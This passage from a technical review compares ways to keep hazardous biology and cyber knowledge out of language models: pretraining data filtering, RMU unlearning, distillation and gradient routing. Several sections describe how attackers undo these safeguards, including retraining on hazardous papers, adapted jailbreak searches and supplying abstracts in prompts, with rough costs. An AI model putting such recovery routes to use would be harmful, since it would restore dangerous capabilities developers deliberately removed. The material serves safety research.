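The classifier with the best test score therefore produced the worst filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that a model learns what counts as harmful better from examples than from instructions. The first explanation is plausible, because a chatbot's answer to an exam question looks very different from a scanned patent or a forum argument.

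A developer can guard against this by having experts check the classifier's decisions on the actual corpus. If only one document in a thousand is hazardous, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about ten, so the experts should draw most of their sample from documents that scored just below the threshold. The developer can also train a pair of small models with each candidate filter. This second check revealed the problem with Anthropic's two-step filter.

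With the small classifier alone, the result was better. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the WMDP questions correctly, and the filtered one 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the score above guessing, which is 25% on a four-choice test:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model's margin over guessing is 2.9 percentage points smaller than the unfiltered model's, a reduction of 33%.

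Subtracting the guesses is right, because filtering should not push a model below 25%. But the percentage makes the effect sound larger than it was, because the unfiltered model could answer so few questions without guessing. If a model guesses at random whenever it hasn't learned the answer, the unfiltered model's score of 33.7% means that it had learned about 12 answers in 100, and the filtered model's score of 30.8% means that it had learned about 8, a difference of about four.

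The drop of 2.9 points is probably not a fluke, because it is several times the uncertainty of 0.4 points that Chen and colleagues give for each score. They also found no significant loss in general knowledge, programming or prose, though the results for mathematics were too noisy to interpret. But the experiment is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a model that knows the subject well. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) reports a score of 79% on the biology part of WMDP for an ordinary 14-billion-weight model that anyone can download. A filter that makes a weak model lose four answers in 100 might make that one lose ten, or sixty. Chen and colleagues also did not test how easily someone could put the knowledge back.

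### Deep Ignorance: a cheap filter on a larger model

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Their filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory techniques, that a language model extracted from the hazardous papers. Any document with at least two of these terms goes to the second stage, a ModernBERT classifier that estimates the probability that the document is hazardous.

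The classifier used a very cautious cut-off, removing a document if the estimated probability was above about 1%. In a separate run with a 50% cut-off, the filter removed less than 1% of the pretraining documents.

The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged. On a test set in which just over a third of the documents were hazardous, the blocklist flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, and 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. On the real corpus it removed 8.4% of the documents, about 35 million out of 410 million. If one document in a thousand in that corpus was hazardous, about 1% of the removed documents were hazardous.

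Building the filter and running both stages over the whole corpus added only 0.83% to the computation for training the model. About half of that went on generating examples for the classifier, and scanning the corpus took about 0.25%. A developer training a much larger model could reuse the same classifier, so filtering should add an even smaller percentage.

O'Brien and colleagues tested several combinations of the two filtering stages in the main part of pretraining and in a shorter final part, which contained much more scientific text. They measured biology knowledge with the usual four-choice questions and with a version that never showed the model the four choices together. In that version, they checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects.

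| Filter in main part / final part | WMDP biology, four choices | WMDP biology, choices hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist / blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist / both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Both stages / both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

When the answer choices were hidden, every filter reduced the model's score to roughly the level of guessing. In the four-choice format, the filters removed between 42% and 50% of the model's margin over guessing, compared with 33% in Anthropic's experiment. General knowledge scores fell by less than two points, and differences that small between single training runs could easily be due to chance.

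#### Answers a model can guess without the question

The two formats give such different results because a model can answer many WMDP questions correctly without knowing any virology. O'Brien and colleagues showed three large models only the answer choices. The models still scored between 50% and 55%, and 405 of the 1,273 biology questions were answered correctly by all three. Wrong answers are often too short, too absolute or obviously silly, so a good test-taker can eliminate them.

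The four-choice scores in the table therefore leave out those 405 questions. On the full test, the model with the strictest filter scored 39.9%. A model could get that score without knowing any of the answers, because always picking the longest answer scores higher than 39.9%. The score would mean that the model knew about a fifth of the answers only if it guessed at random on the rest.

The problem also affects comparisons between models. The strictest filter lowered the score from 73% to 49% on the 405 guessable questions and from 43% to 35% on the rest, which require knowledge. Including the guessable questions made the filter's effect in percentage points look much larger than it was on the rest.

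An evaluator can largely correct for this by running the test twice, once with the questions and once without. If a filtered model scores 45% with the questions and 42% without them, its knowledge accounts for about 3 points rather than 20.

Low scores can also mislead if a model isn't used to multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training a filtered model and an unfiltered one on nearly 99,000 such questions, after removing any that might teach hazardous biology. Both models gained about 2 points on WMDP and the gap between them remained, so the filtered model did know less.

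Even a perfect version of WMDP would test only recognition of facts. It doesn't test whether a model can plan an experiment, notice that a culture has died or decide what to try next, which are the things a weapon-maker would want help with. A filtered model that fails WMDP presumably does worse at those tasks too, but none of the three groups measured this.

#### Retraining the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues' retraining attack used 300 million tokens from the papers closest to the hazardous topics and ran for 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted it much better than unfiltered models protected by *circuit breaking*, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect, even when the retraining text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. Retraining on Wikipedia didn't change the filtered models' WMDP scores,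 as one would expect if they had no hidden hazardous knowledge to uncover.

Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour, so any real obstacle must be collecting the text. In the version of their paper that appeared at a 2026 machine-learning conference, O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how the effort of collecting truly hazardous text relates to how well retraining on it would work.

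In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the same models and dispute that filtering itself explains the models' resistance to tampering. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore treat the 300 million tokens as the result of one set of attacks, not a guaranteed minimum.

Some researchers are trying to make filtered capabilities even harder to recover. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on a corpus without medical text and, throughout pretraining, also trained them to predict medical text badly. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-weight model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical retraining text as one trained with filtering alone. They too measure resistance by counting retraining tokens, so the dispute about the Deep Ignorance models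 may extend to theirs.

Teaching a model false facts worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and mixed the altered versions into the training data. The false papers often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores, though the researchers had expected them to make the models even worse at the subject. They guess that text full of biological vocabulary made the models better at picking out plausible answers.

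#### When the prompt contains the information

Filtering failed most clearly when the prompt contained a relevant abstract, because the filtered models then did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous papers and had Claude write a question about each. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer, a layperson would find hard, and anyone with the abstract would find trivial.

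Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous text whatever its source. The two methods complement each other, but no combination of defences worked when the attackers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

The combination therefore suits a hosted model, which users can't retrain in secret, better than published weights.

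### Removing words instead of documents

Filters that remove whole documents have to classify a cookery page with one paragraph on food poisoning as either medical or not. Rathi and Radford found that such mixed documents are the norm in their corpus of educational web pages, where only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Filtering by document therefore discards the non-medical half as well, and leaves scattered medical passages in the documents it keeps.

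They filtered single tokens instead, in two ways. In *loss masking*, the model still reads a medical token but never trains on predicting it. The training loss becomes

loss = −Σ m_t ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

where x_t is token number t, p is the probability that the model gives it after reading the earlier tokens, and m_t is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In *removal*, a meaningless placeholder also takes the medical token's place in the text, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps the sentences readable, but the model can still pick something up from reading the medical words. Removal prevents that but leaves holes in the text.

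Tokens must be labelled before they can be filtered, and people can't label millions of them by hand. Rathi and Radford used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each tending to respond to one kind of content. They had Claude identify the medical features, of which there were about 600, and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, so that the filter would catch a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not only its last word.

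This was too expensive for a whole corpus, so they used the labels to train a small classifier that reads the text in both directions. It reached an F1 of 0.89 on web pages, compared with 0.81 for a larger off-the-shelf model not specialised in medical text.

#### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on unfiltered, document-filtered and token-filtered data. They report that, for the largest model, removing tokens slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold, measured in compute, compared with about 30-fold for filtering documents.

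To calculate the slowdown, they plotted the unfiltered models' loss on medical articles against the computation used to train them. They then used the curve to find how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered model's loss. The slowdown is C_f / C_b, where C_f is the computation used to train the filtered model and C_b is the amount read off the curve.

It is easier to picture as model size. In these experiments the amount of data grew in step with the number of weights, so computation grew roughly with the square of the size. The square root of 7,000 is about 84. On medical text, the token-filtered model with 1.8 billion weights was therefore about as good as an unfiltered model with 22 million. With document filtering, the equivalent is about 330 million. (The smallest model in the comparison had 61 million weights, so the 7,000 seems to depend on extending the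 curve beyond the models they trained. The exact number deserves less trust than the large gap between the two methods.)

The slowdown measures how far behind the filtered model is, but an attacker's effort to catch up is a separate quantity. An attacker with the weights starts from a model that has already learned grammar, chemistry and cell biology, and only has to train it on medicine.

In the other tests, token filtering also removed more knowledge than document filtering. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. When Rathi and Radford had the models write free answers to common health questions, correctness fell about tenfold with token filtering and much less with document filtering. Asked how adults usually get botulism, one token-filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The document-filtered model answered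 with food poisoning but got the bacteria wrong. The free answers are stronger evidence than a multiple-choice score because a model can't arrive at them by elimination.

Filtering out medical knowledge slightly reduced performance in biology, which is closely related to medicine, but did not noticeably reduce it in other sciences or the humanities. When both methods removed the same amount of medical knowledge, token filtering harmed biology performance less than document filtering did.

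#### The comparison with unlearning

Rathi and Radford also retrained their models on medical text to see how quickly each would match the unfiltered one. One of these models had learned medicine and then undergone RMU, an unlearning method that replaces a model's internal response to a subject with noise.

At 1.8 billion weights, catching up took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning, 3 times as many after loss masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The unlearned model at first seemed to have by far the least knowledge, but its loss fell steeply within a few steps because unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge.

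The 1.5 figure is far below the advantage that O'Brien and colleagues report for document filtering, which is more than tenfold over post-training safeguards. The two groups used different subjects, model sizes and opponents, and they measured recovery differently, so both results can be right. But a developer shouldn't assume that a document filter will always be ten times as durable as unlearning, and would have to run the comparison on its own model.

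With every method Rathi and Radford tested, larger models needed a smaller fraction of their original training computation to recover the targeted capability. That fraction shrank fastest for unlearning, so filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size.

### Bad labels

Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with the labels about 11% of the time. To find out how much such errors matter, they flipped some of its decisions at random and trained new models on the resulting data. Even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective, though further errors made progressively less difference.

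A developer with a mediocre classifier can partly compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text. The filter then removes nearly all of the hazardous text and a good deal of harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left. Lowering the threshold reduces performance somewhat on all subjects, so it suits a developer with computation and data to spare.

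Crude labels were less of a problem than random errors. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its document or sentence, the token classifiers were only slightly worse. Token classifiers trained on a weak classifier's labels did better than that weak classifier, while document classifiers trained the same way did worse than the one that labeled their data. This is encouraging for real hazards, where a developer may have experts who can say that a paper is dangerous but don't have time to mark the dangerous words.

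However, random flips are an easier test than a real filter's mistakes, because a real classifier tends to fail on whole categories, such as text in another language or hazardous advice worded informally. A model could learn a lot from one such category.

### Does an ignorant model still know when to refuse?

A developer that filters out a subject will usually want the model to refuse questions about it instead of making up dangerous nonsense. It seems plausible that a model has to understand a hazard to recognise it. The mixed results from filtering toxic text suggested this.

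Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The loss-masked model refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

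The researchers think that the token-filtered model learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. That is much easier than judging whether a sentence is toxic, because toxic sentences use words that also appear in harmless ones. A drawback appeared when the researchers examined the models' internals. They could tell medical from non-medical text about as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but they had more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

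Lee and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about refusals. During training they put a special marker before hazardous sentences, then taught the model to give the hazardous answer after the marker and to refuse without the marker, which users never get. They tested this method and ordinary refusal training on the same 14-billion-parameter model. Of 166 harmless virology questions from a general exam, the model refused 97 after ordinary refusal training and 33 after training with their method.

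They also varied how many of the hazardous answers in the training data were correct. Models that knew more about the hazardous subject tended to be better at refusing only the hazardous questions, with a moderate correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs.

The two results are more compatible than they seem, because the models had different tasks. Rathi and Radford's models had to separate medicine from everything else, and unfamiliarity is a good enough signal for that. Lee and colleagues' models had to separate hazardous virology from ordinary virology, which requires some knowledge of virology. The second task is closer to what a developer of a hosted model needs a model to do. It also becomes important for a filtered model that can search the web, because the model then has to judge papers on a subject that was filtered out of its training data.

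Lee and colleagues' method is a form of gating because it leaves all the hazardous knowledge in the model and relies on the attacker not having the weights.

### From medicine to a real hazard

Medicine is a convenient stand-in partly because medical text is so common. Rathi and Radford's classifier flagged almost a fifth of the documents in their corpus, so it largely avoided the low precision that comes with looking for rare documents. Medical text also has its own vocabulary. Instructions for enhancing a virus, by contrast, would be a tiny part of any corpus and would share nearly all their words with vaccine research.

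*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review, concludes that filtering training data seems to build durable safeguards when it covers an entire area of science or engineering, but not when it covers a niche scientific topic. A likely reason is that a model can learn most of what it needs for a niche topic from the rest of the field, and can get the remainder from a little retraining or a few documents that the filter missed.

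A narrow prohibition may be hard to implement by filtering training data. The capabilities that are easiest to justify forbidding are narrow, such as making a pandemic virus more transmissible, but withholding that capability durably may require removing much of virology. The blocklist in Deep Ignorance was similarly broad, removing 35 million documents to catch what may have been a few hundred thousand.

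It is also unclear how these findings apply to the largest models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, the opposite of what one would expect from research on data poisoning. Their result is the stronger evidence for models of up to 1.8 billion weights, because they tested filtering directly in that range. They warn that the trend could reverse in larger models, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a few that a user supplies.

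Leading developers could settle the question by training a series of larger models on filtered and unfiltered data and publishing the scores. So far, their documentation often leaves out even how much data they filtered. The evidence is also limited to text, while *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers models that learn from protein sequences.

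## Removing a capability after training, or confining it during training

Developers can filter training data only before training, and filtering removes knowledge of the subject for every user of the model. A developer that has already trained a model can try unlearning. One that has not yet trained its model, and wants some users to have that knowledge, can confine it to a part of the network that can be removed later. The evidence on unlearning is mostly discouraging if the weights might be stolen or published. Confinement has much better evidence behind it, which makes it harder to justify never training the capability at all.

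### How RMU disrupts a subject

Li and colleagues introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) together with the WMDP benchmark, and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still lists RMU among the most widely used unlearning methods. RMU acts on a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes text. These numbers contain the information the model has extracted from the text so far.

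The developer needs a collection of hazardous text, a collection of harmless text, and a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. It picks one layer, draws a random direction u and chooses a length c. Then it trains the model to make the following quantity small, as Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write it:

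L = E_forget ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the model's activations at the chosen layer when it reads text x, and h₀(x) is the same for the frozen copy. E is an average over a collection of text, and ‖ ‖² is a squared distance. The first term pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, c·u. The second term keeps the activations for harmless text close to those of the frozen copy, and α sets its weight.

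Suppose the activations were only two numbers. With u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, the target is (6, 8). A hazardous sentence with activations (3, 1) is at a squared distance of 3² + 7² = 58 from the target, so training moves its activations a long way. If a harmless sentence's activations have drifted from (2, 5) to (2.1, 5), the squared distance between the old and new activations is 0.01, which adds 1 to the total when α = 100.

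After successful training, the later layers receive almost the same numbers for every hazardous sentence, so they receive very little information about what the sentence says. Dang and colleagues show that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which is why its answers are wrong or gibberish. They also find that RMU works less well in the middle and later layers, where activations can be longer than c, and that adjusting c to the activations' length largely fixes this.

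*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports a 7-billion-parameter model's test scores before and after RMU. The model's score on the WMDP biology questions fell from 64.4% to 29.9%, not far above guessing, while its general knowledge score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

Performance fell more in subjects close to the hazardous material. An early version of the method left scores in college biology and college computer science largely intact but greatly lowered those in virology and computer security. Li and colleagues had used Wikipedia articles as the harmless text because text closer to the hazardous subject tended to reteach the model what it was supposed to lose.

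### Why most of the knowledge survives

Both terms of RMU's objective concern activations at one layer, and neither measures whether a fact is still in the weights. A model can satisfy them by responding with noise to signs of a hazardous subject, while the facts stay in its weights. In the early version, Li and colleagues changed only three neighbouring layers, and Łucki and colleagues traced much of RMU's effect to about 0.9% of the model's weights.

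Testing whether unlearning has removed a fact from a model is hard. If an evaluator retrains the model on the hazardous subject and its score rises, the retraining may have uncovered old knowledge or taught new knowledge. To distinguish the two, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made a model unlearn a set of facts unrelated to one another, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the others. Learning the year of one event doesn't help a model guess the year of another, so any improvement on the untaught facts must come from information still in the weights.

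Under their strict definition, unlearning has removed an answer only if the final weights give no clue to it. For example, if unlearning has removed the year the World Health Organization was founded, the weights should not help determine whether 1948 or 1949 is right. Formally, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning process, Y is the answer, and I is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

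Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3, a downloadable model with 8 billion weights. They used three datasets: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from unrelated school and university subjects, and a version of WMDP without questions that revealed each other's answers. They tried RMU and two other methods, one that trains the model to predict the hazardous text badly and one that trains it on wrong answers. They considered only settings that reduced the model's accuracy by no more than 5% on material it was meant to keep. For each dataset, they then retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others.

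After retraining, the unlearned model's accuracy on facts left out of the retraining was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This ratio somewhat overstates the recovery, because a model that knew nothing would still get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 80%, for example, a recovery of 88% would be a score of 70.4%. Counting only the margin over guessing, that is 45.4 points out of 55, or 83%, so most of the knowledge had survived by either measure.

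Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on material it should have kept fell to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the event years. So the problem isn't only that developers unlearn too gently in order to protect useful abilities.

Deeb and Roger got different results for invented facts. They taught the model random birth years for made-up people and then had it unlearn them. RMU again mostly hid the facts, but with the other two methods the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above what guessing would give. They suspect that facts added late in training are shallower and easier to erase. Many unlearning experiments use invented facts because the experimenters know exactly what the model was taught. Those experiments may make unlearning look much more durable than it would be for virology learned in pretraining.

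A model that passes this test may still contain the knowledge, since a method could hide each fact in a separate place, and uncovering some of them would then do little to uncover the rest. The test also doesn't work for skills. Nobody can divide programming into parts so unrelated that practice in one doesn't help with another, so there is no equivalent way to tell whether practice uncovered a model's hidden hacking ability or taught it to hack again.

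#### Unlearning compared with refusal training

Łucki and colleagues reached much the same conclusion by attacking unlearned models in several ways. A small amount of further training on harmless text unrelated to the hazardous subject brought the RMU model's score from 29.9% back to 61.6%. A copy trained only to refuse hazardous questions reached 57.0% after the same treatment, so RMU was, if anything, slightly easier to undo than ordinary refusal training. Another method recovered the full original score without changing the weights.

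A model treated with a third unlearning method, NPO, recovered less, reaching only 52.7%, but the method had also lowered its general knowledge by six points. With somewhat more harmless training, all of the models regained everything they had lost.

A developer should therefore treat unlearning as a form of gating when an attacker might have the weights. Unlearning can still be useful on a hosted model, which users can't retrain. Li and colleagues ran an automated jailbreak search that quickly broke the original model but got only gibberish from the unlearned one after hours of trying. But Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to target unlearning, and the prompts it found raised the RMU model's score to 53.9%. The search needed access to the weights, so it threatens a hosted model more if a similar model is available for download.

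### Attempts to make unlearning last

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a partial explanation of why RMU's unlearning is so easy to reverse. RMU makes large changes to activations along the few directions in which they vary most, and later training can easily undo those changes. The paper proposes a variant that changes activations only along the minor directions.

Das and Roy (November 2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, used a more targeted method. They paired each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic, then swapped activations between the two to find which of the model's components caused it to treat the two differently. Within those components, they identified the directions that separated hazardous from harmless questions, and removed only the parts of those directions that didn't overlap with directions the model needed for ordinary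 tasks.

On an 8-billion-weight model, the average WMDP score fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, and the model kept 95.8% of its performance on general tests. A cruder method that changed the whole network reached a similar WMDP score but kept only 87.4%. Das and Roy report that their method took about 1/34 as long as retraining all the weights. The WMDP score fell about as much in cybersecurity as in biology, but the questions are multiple-choice, and a model can do badly on the cybersecurity ones and still be good at finding flaws in code.

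Das and Roy also measured how much hazardous and useful abilities overlap inside the model, on a scale from 0 (no shared directions) to 1 (complete overlap). The results were between 0.19 and 0.32, so the abilities can be partly but not fully separated. Editing 1% of the weights reduced the WMDP score to 41.2% and kept 96.1% of general performance. Editing 5% lowered the WMDP score by only another 2.4 points, while general performance dropped to 91.8%.

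The knowledge still came back, though more slowly than with the other methods. With enough retraining the scores rose substantially, and Das and Roy describe recovery as "delayed rather than prevented". Two years of better methods have made unlearning more precise, which matters for users who would otherwise lose useful abilities, but they have not made it dependable against someone who has the weights.

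#### Teaching a fresh network

*Distillation* is training one model, the student, to imitate another model's outputs. Developers already use it to make small, cheap versions of large models. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed in two experiments that it also makes unlearning much more durable.

Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs, on both Korean and English text, until the two were nearly indistinguishable. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. Yet when they retrained it on Korean, it regained the language far faster than the English-only model learned it. A network that started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model,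 because it had no leftover Korean to recover.

In practice, a developer doesn't have a model that never saw the hazardous text, but it can use a model that has undergone unlearning as the teacher. This teacher suppresses the hazardous knowledge, so little of it reaches the student, which learns only from the teacher's outputs. In these small experiments, the students resisted retraining much better than their teachers did, and some were almost as resistant as models trained on perfectly filtered data.

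Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. The weights before repair are

θ_new = (1 − α) θ_old + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets how strong the noise is, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. At α = 0 nothing changes. The closer α gets to 1, the less of the hidden knowledge survives and the more training the repair takes. At its strongest setting, the method matched the durability of perfect filtering for 60 to 80% of the computation, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

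One experiment tested unlearning on a skill, trying to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The best unlearned teacher model still solved 80% of addition and subtraction problems but only 1.3% of multiplication and division problems, and distilling it into a student model made the loss last. This is encouraging, but telling multiplication from addition is much easier than telling attacking software from defending it.

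The results on WMDP were weaker. In a 2-billion-parameter model, damage and repair slowed the return of both biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but lowered general knowledge scores by 4.88%, and other unlearning methods achieved a similar trade-off. The results were probably weaker because the repair was very short, using text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus. A large developer could afford a longer repair, but nobody has published results from one.

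A developer that already plans to distil its model can apply unlearning first with little extra work. The original model still exists afterwards, so the developer has to decide whether to keep it for approved users or delete it.

### Gradient routing: choosing where a subject is stored

Unlearning is difficult largely because nobody controls where a model stores what it learns. For each batch of text, ordinary training computes a *gradient*, a list of how each weight should change to predict that batch better. It then adjusts all the weights accordingly, so knowledge of virology can end up in any of them. *Gradient routing*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, blocks some of these changes depending on the text's topic, so that virology papers can change only the weights set aside for virology. After training, the developer deletes those weights.

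Shilov and colleagues tested a version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM, in December 2025. It sorts the training text into three groups:

- When the text is labelled hazardous, the whole network reads it, but only the reserved weights change.
- When the text is labelled harmless, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
- When the label is uncertain or missing, training proceeds normally and every weight can change.

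In the Wikipedia experiment, the model had 254 million weights and biology made up 3.7% of the training text. In each layer, Shilov and colleagues reserved for biology one of the 32 attention heads, which combine information from different places in the text, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token. They compared this method with two filters, one that removed only articles labelled as biology and one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

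At any given level of general performance, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Its performance in medicine, chemistry and environmental science fell between theirs. Apparently it learned useful things from articles in those fields, which the stricter filter removed, but learned less biology from them than the model trained with the looser filter did.

The SGTM model was as resistant to retraining as the strictly filtered one, and both needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology. Part of that resistance may come from the SGTM model being slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model of equal general ability, the two relearned biology at about the same rate towards the end of retraining.

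#### What happens to text without a label

More surprisingly, gradient routing also lets developers remove most of what a model learns from hazardous text that nobody has labelled. The reserved weights have already specialised in the subject, so they tend to absorb the unlabelled text too, and the developer then deletes them. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring which weights changed most when a trained model was given text with no masking. Text on the removed subject mainly changed the reserved weights.

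They measured the remainder as *leakage*. In the experiment with English and Spanish stories, they left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%, while for filtering it is 100% by definition. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. If that continued in much larger models, it would ease the worry that bigger models need ever more accurate filters.

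Confinement reduces general performance. In the Wikipedia experiment, the loss was roughly equivalent to training with 5 or 6% less computation. The loss was larger in the language experiment, where the finished SGTM model was about as good at English as a filtered model 80% of the way through training. In the biggest training runs, even 5% of the computation costs a lot of money.

### GRAM: several removable subjects in one model

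In July 2026, Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives each layer a core block and small switchable blocks. They trained models on general web text, code and scientific papers, plus four extra domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. In the main experiment, the models had 800 million weights and were trained on about 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million from each domain.

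When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both process it. The module always learns from it, while the core learns only half the time. When the model trains on general text, the core always learns, and a random module is also switched on one time in five so that the core learns to work both with and without a module.

Letting the core learn from some virology papers is a deliberate compromise between removing the capability and preserving the model's other abilities. In tests on children's stories, completely blocking the core from learning the material to be removed gave the cleanest removal but made the model worse at everything it was meant to keep. Letting the core learn from all of that material gave the best performance and the worst removal. A developer can choose a setting in between according to how dangerous the subject is.

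#### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues score each model by its *compute ratio*. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record its loss on each domain throughout training. For another model M and a domain D, the ratio is

CR(M, D) = s(M, D) / s(ordinary, D)

where s(M, D) is the training step at which the ordinary model's loss on D was equal to M's final loss, and s(ordinary, D) is the step for the ordinary model's own final loss. Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and its loss on virology papers passes 2.6 at step 6,000. A model that finishes with a virology loss of 2.6 then has a compute ratio of 0.6. It is as good at predicting virology papers as the ordinary model was 60% of the way through.

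A perfect result would be 1 or more for everything the model should keep and 0 for everything it should lose. Nothing gets near 0, because a model that has never seen a virology paper still learns English, scientific style and a good deal of biology from other text. Filtering is the better yardstick for removal, as the results for children's stories show. In that experiment, Roland and colleagues treated four of the 48 story topics as removable:

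| Method | General stories | Topic kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM and filtering are almost identical in every column. Unlearning looks tolerable until someone retrains the model, and then the removed topics return almost completely. (The unlearning method here, MaxEnt, trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the removed topics.)

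#### Realistic domains and larger models

GRAM also performed much like filtering on the four realistic domains. Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, keeping virology and removing the other three domains. The two methods gave similar results at every size. As the models grew, both fell further behind the ordinary model on the removed domains but stayed close to it on general text. The suggested explanation is that small models mostly learn general language from any text, so they have little specialised knowledge to lose.

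Removal also seemed to resist retraining better in larger models, but this evidence is weaker. The retraining always used about half a million tokens per domain, which is a much smaller share of a large model's training data than of a small one's, and far less than the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. The result for the largest model is also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers ran the two biggest sizes only once and changed part of GRAM's training procedure for the 5-billion-weight model.

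GRAM saves computation by producing several versions of a model in one training run. Roland and colleagues wanted five versions, one with none of the four domains and one with each. Filtering takes five training runs to produce these and GRAM takes one, so GRAM needs about a fifth of the computation. The four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and GRAM kept its virology performance when the other modules were also on. A developer that wants only two versions saves half the computation, and one that wants only the restricted version saves none.

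A simpler method did about as well when all the labels were available. It trains a model on filtered data and then adds an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, for each domain. The adapters interfered with each other when several were on at once, so they suit a developer that would give each approved group one domain. The developer can also test the filtered model before deciding whether to add a virology adapter. With GRAM, the weights contain virology knowledge throughout training, so someone who steals them halfway through gets that knowledge too.

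#### When half the labels are missing

GRAM had its clearest advantage when Roland and colleagues removed half the labels, in models with 400 million weights. Filtering and adapters had to treat unlabelled text as general text, so the models learned the hazardous domains from it. GRAM ran every module on the unlabelled text and relied on absorption. With all the modules removed, its compute ratio on the four domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both alternatives. Its general performance was slightly worse, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

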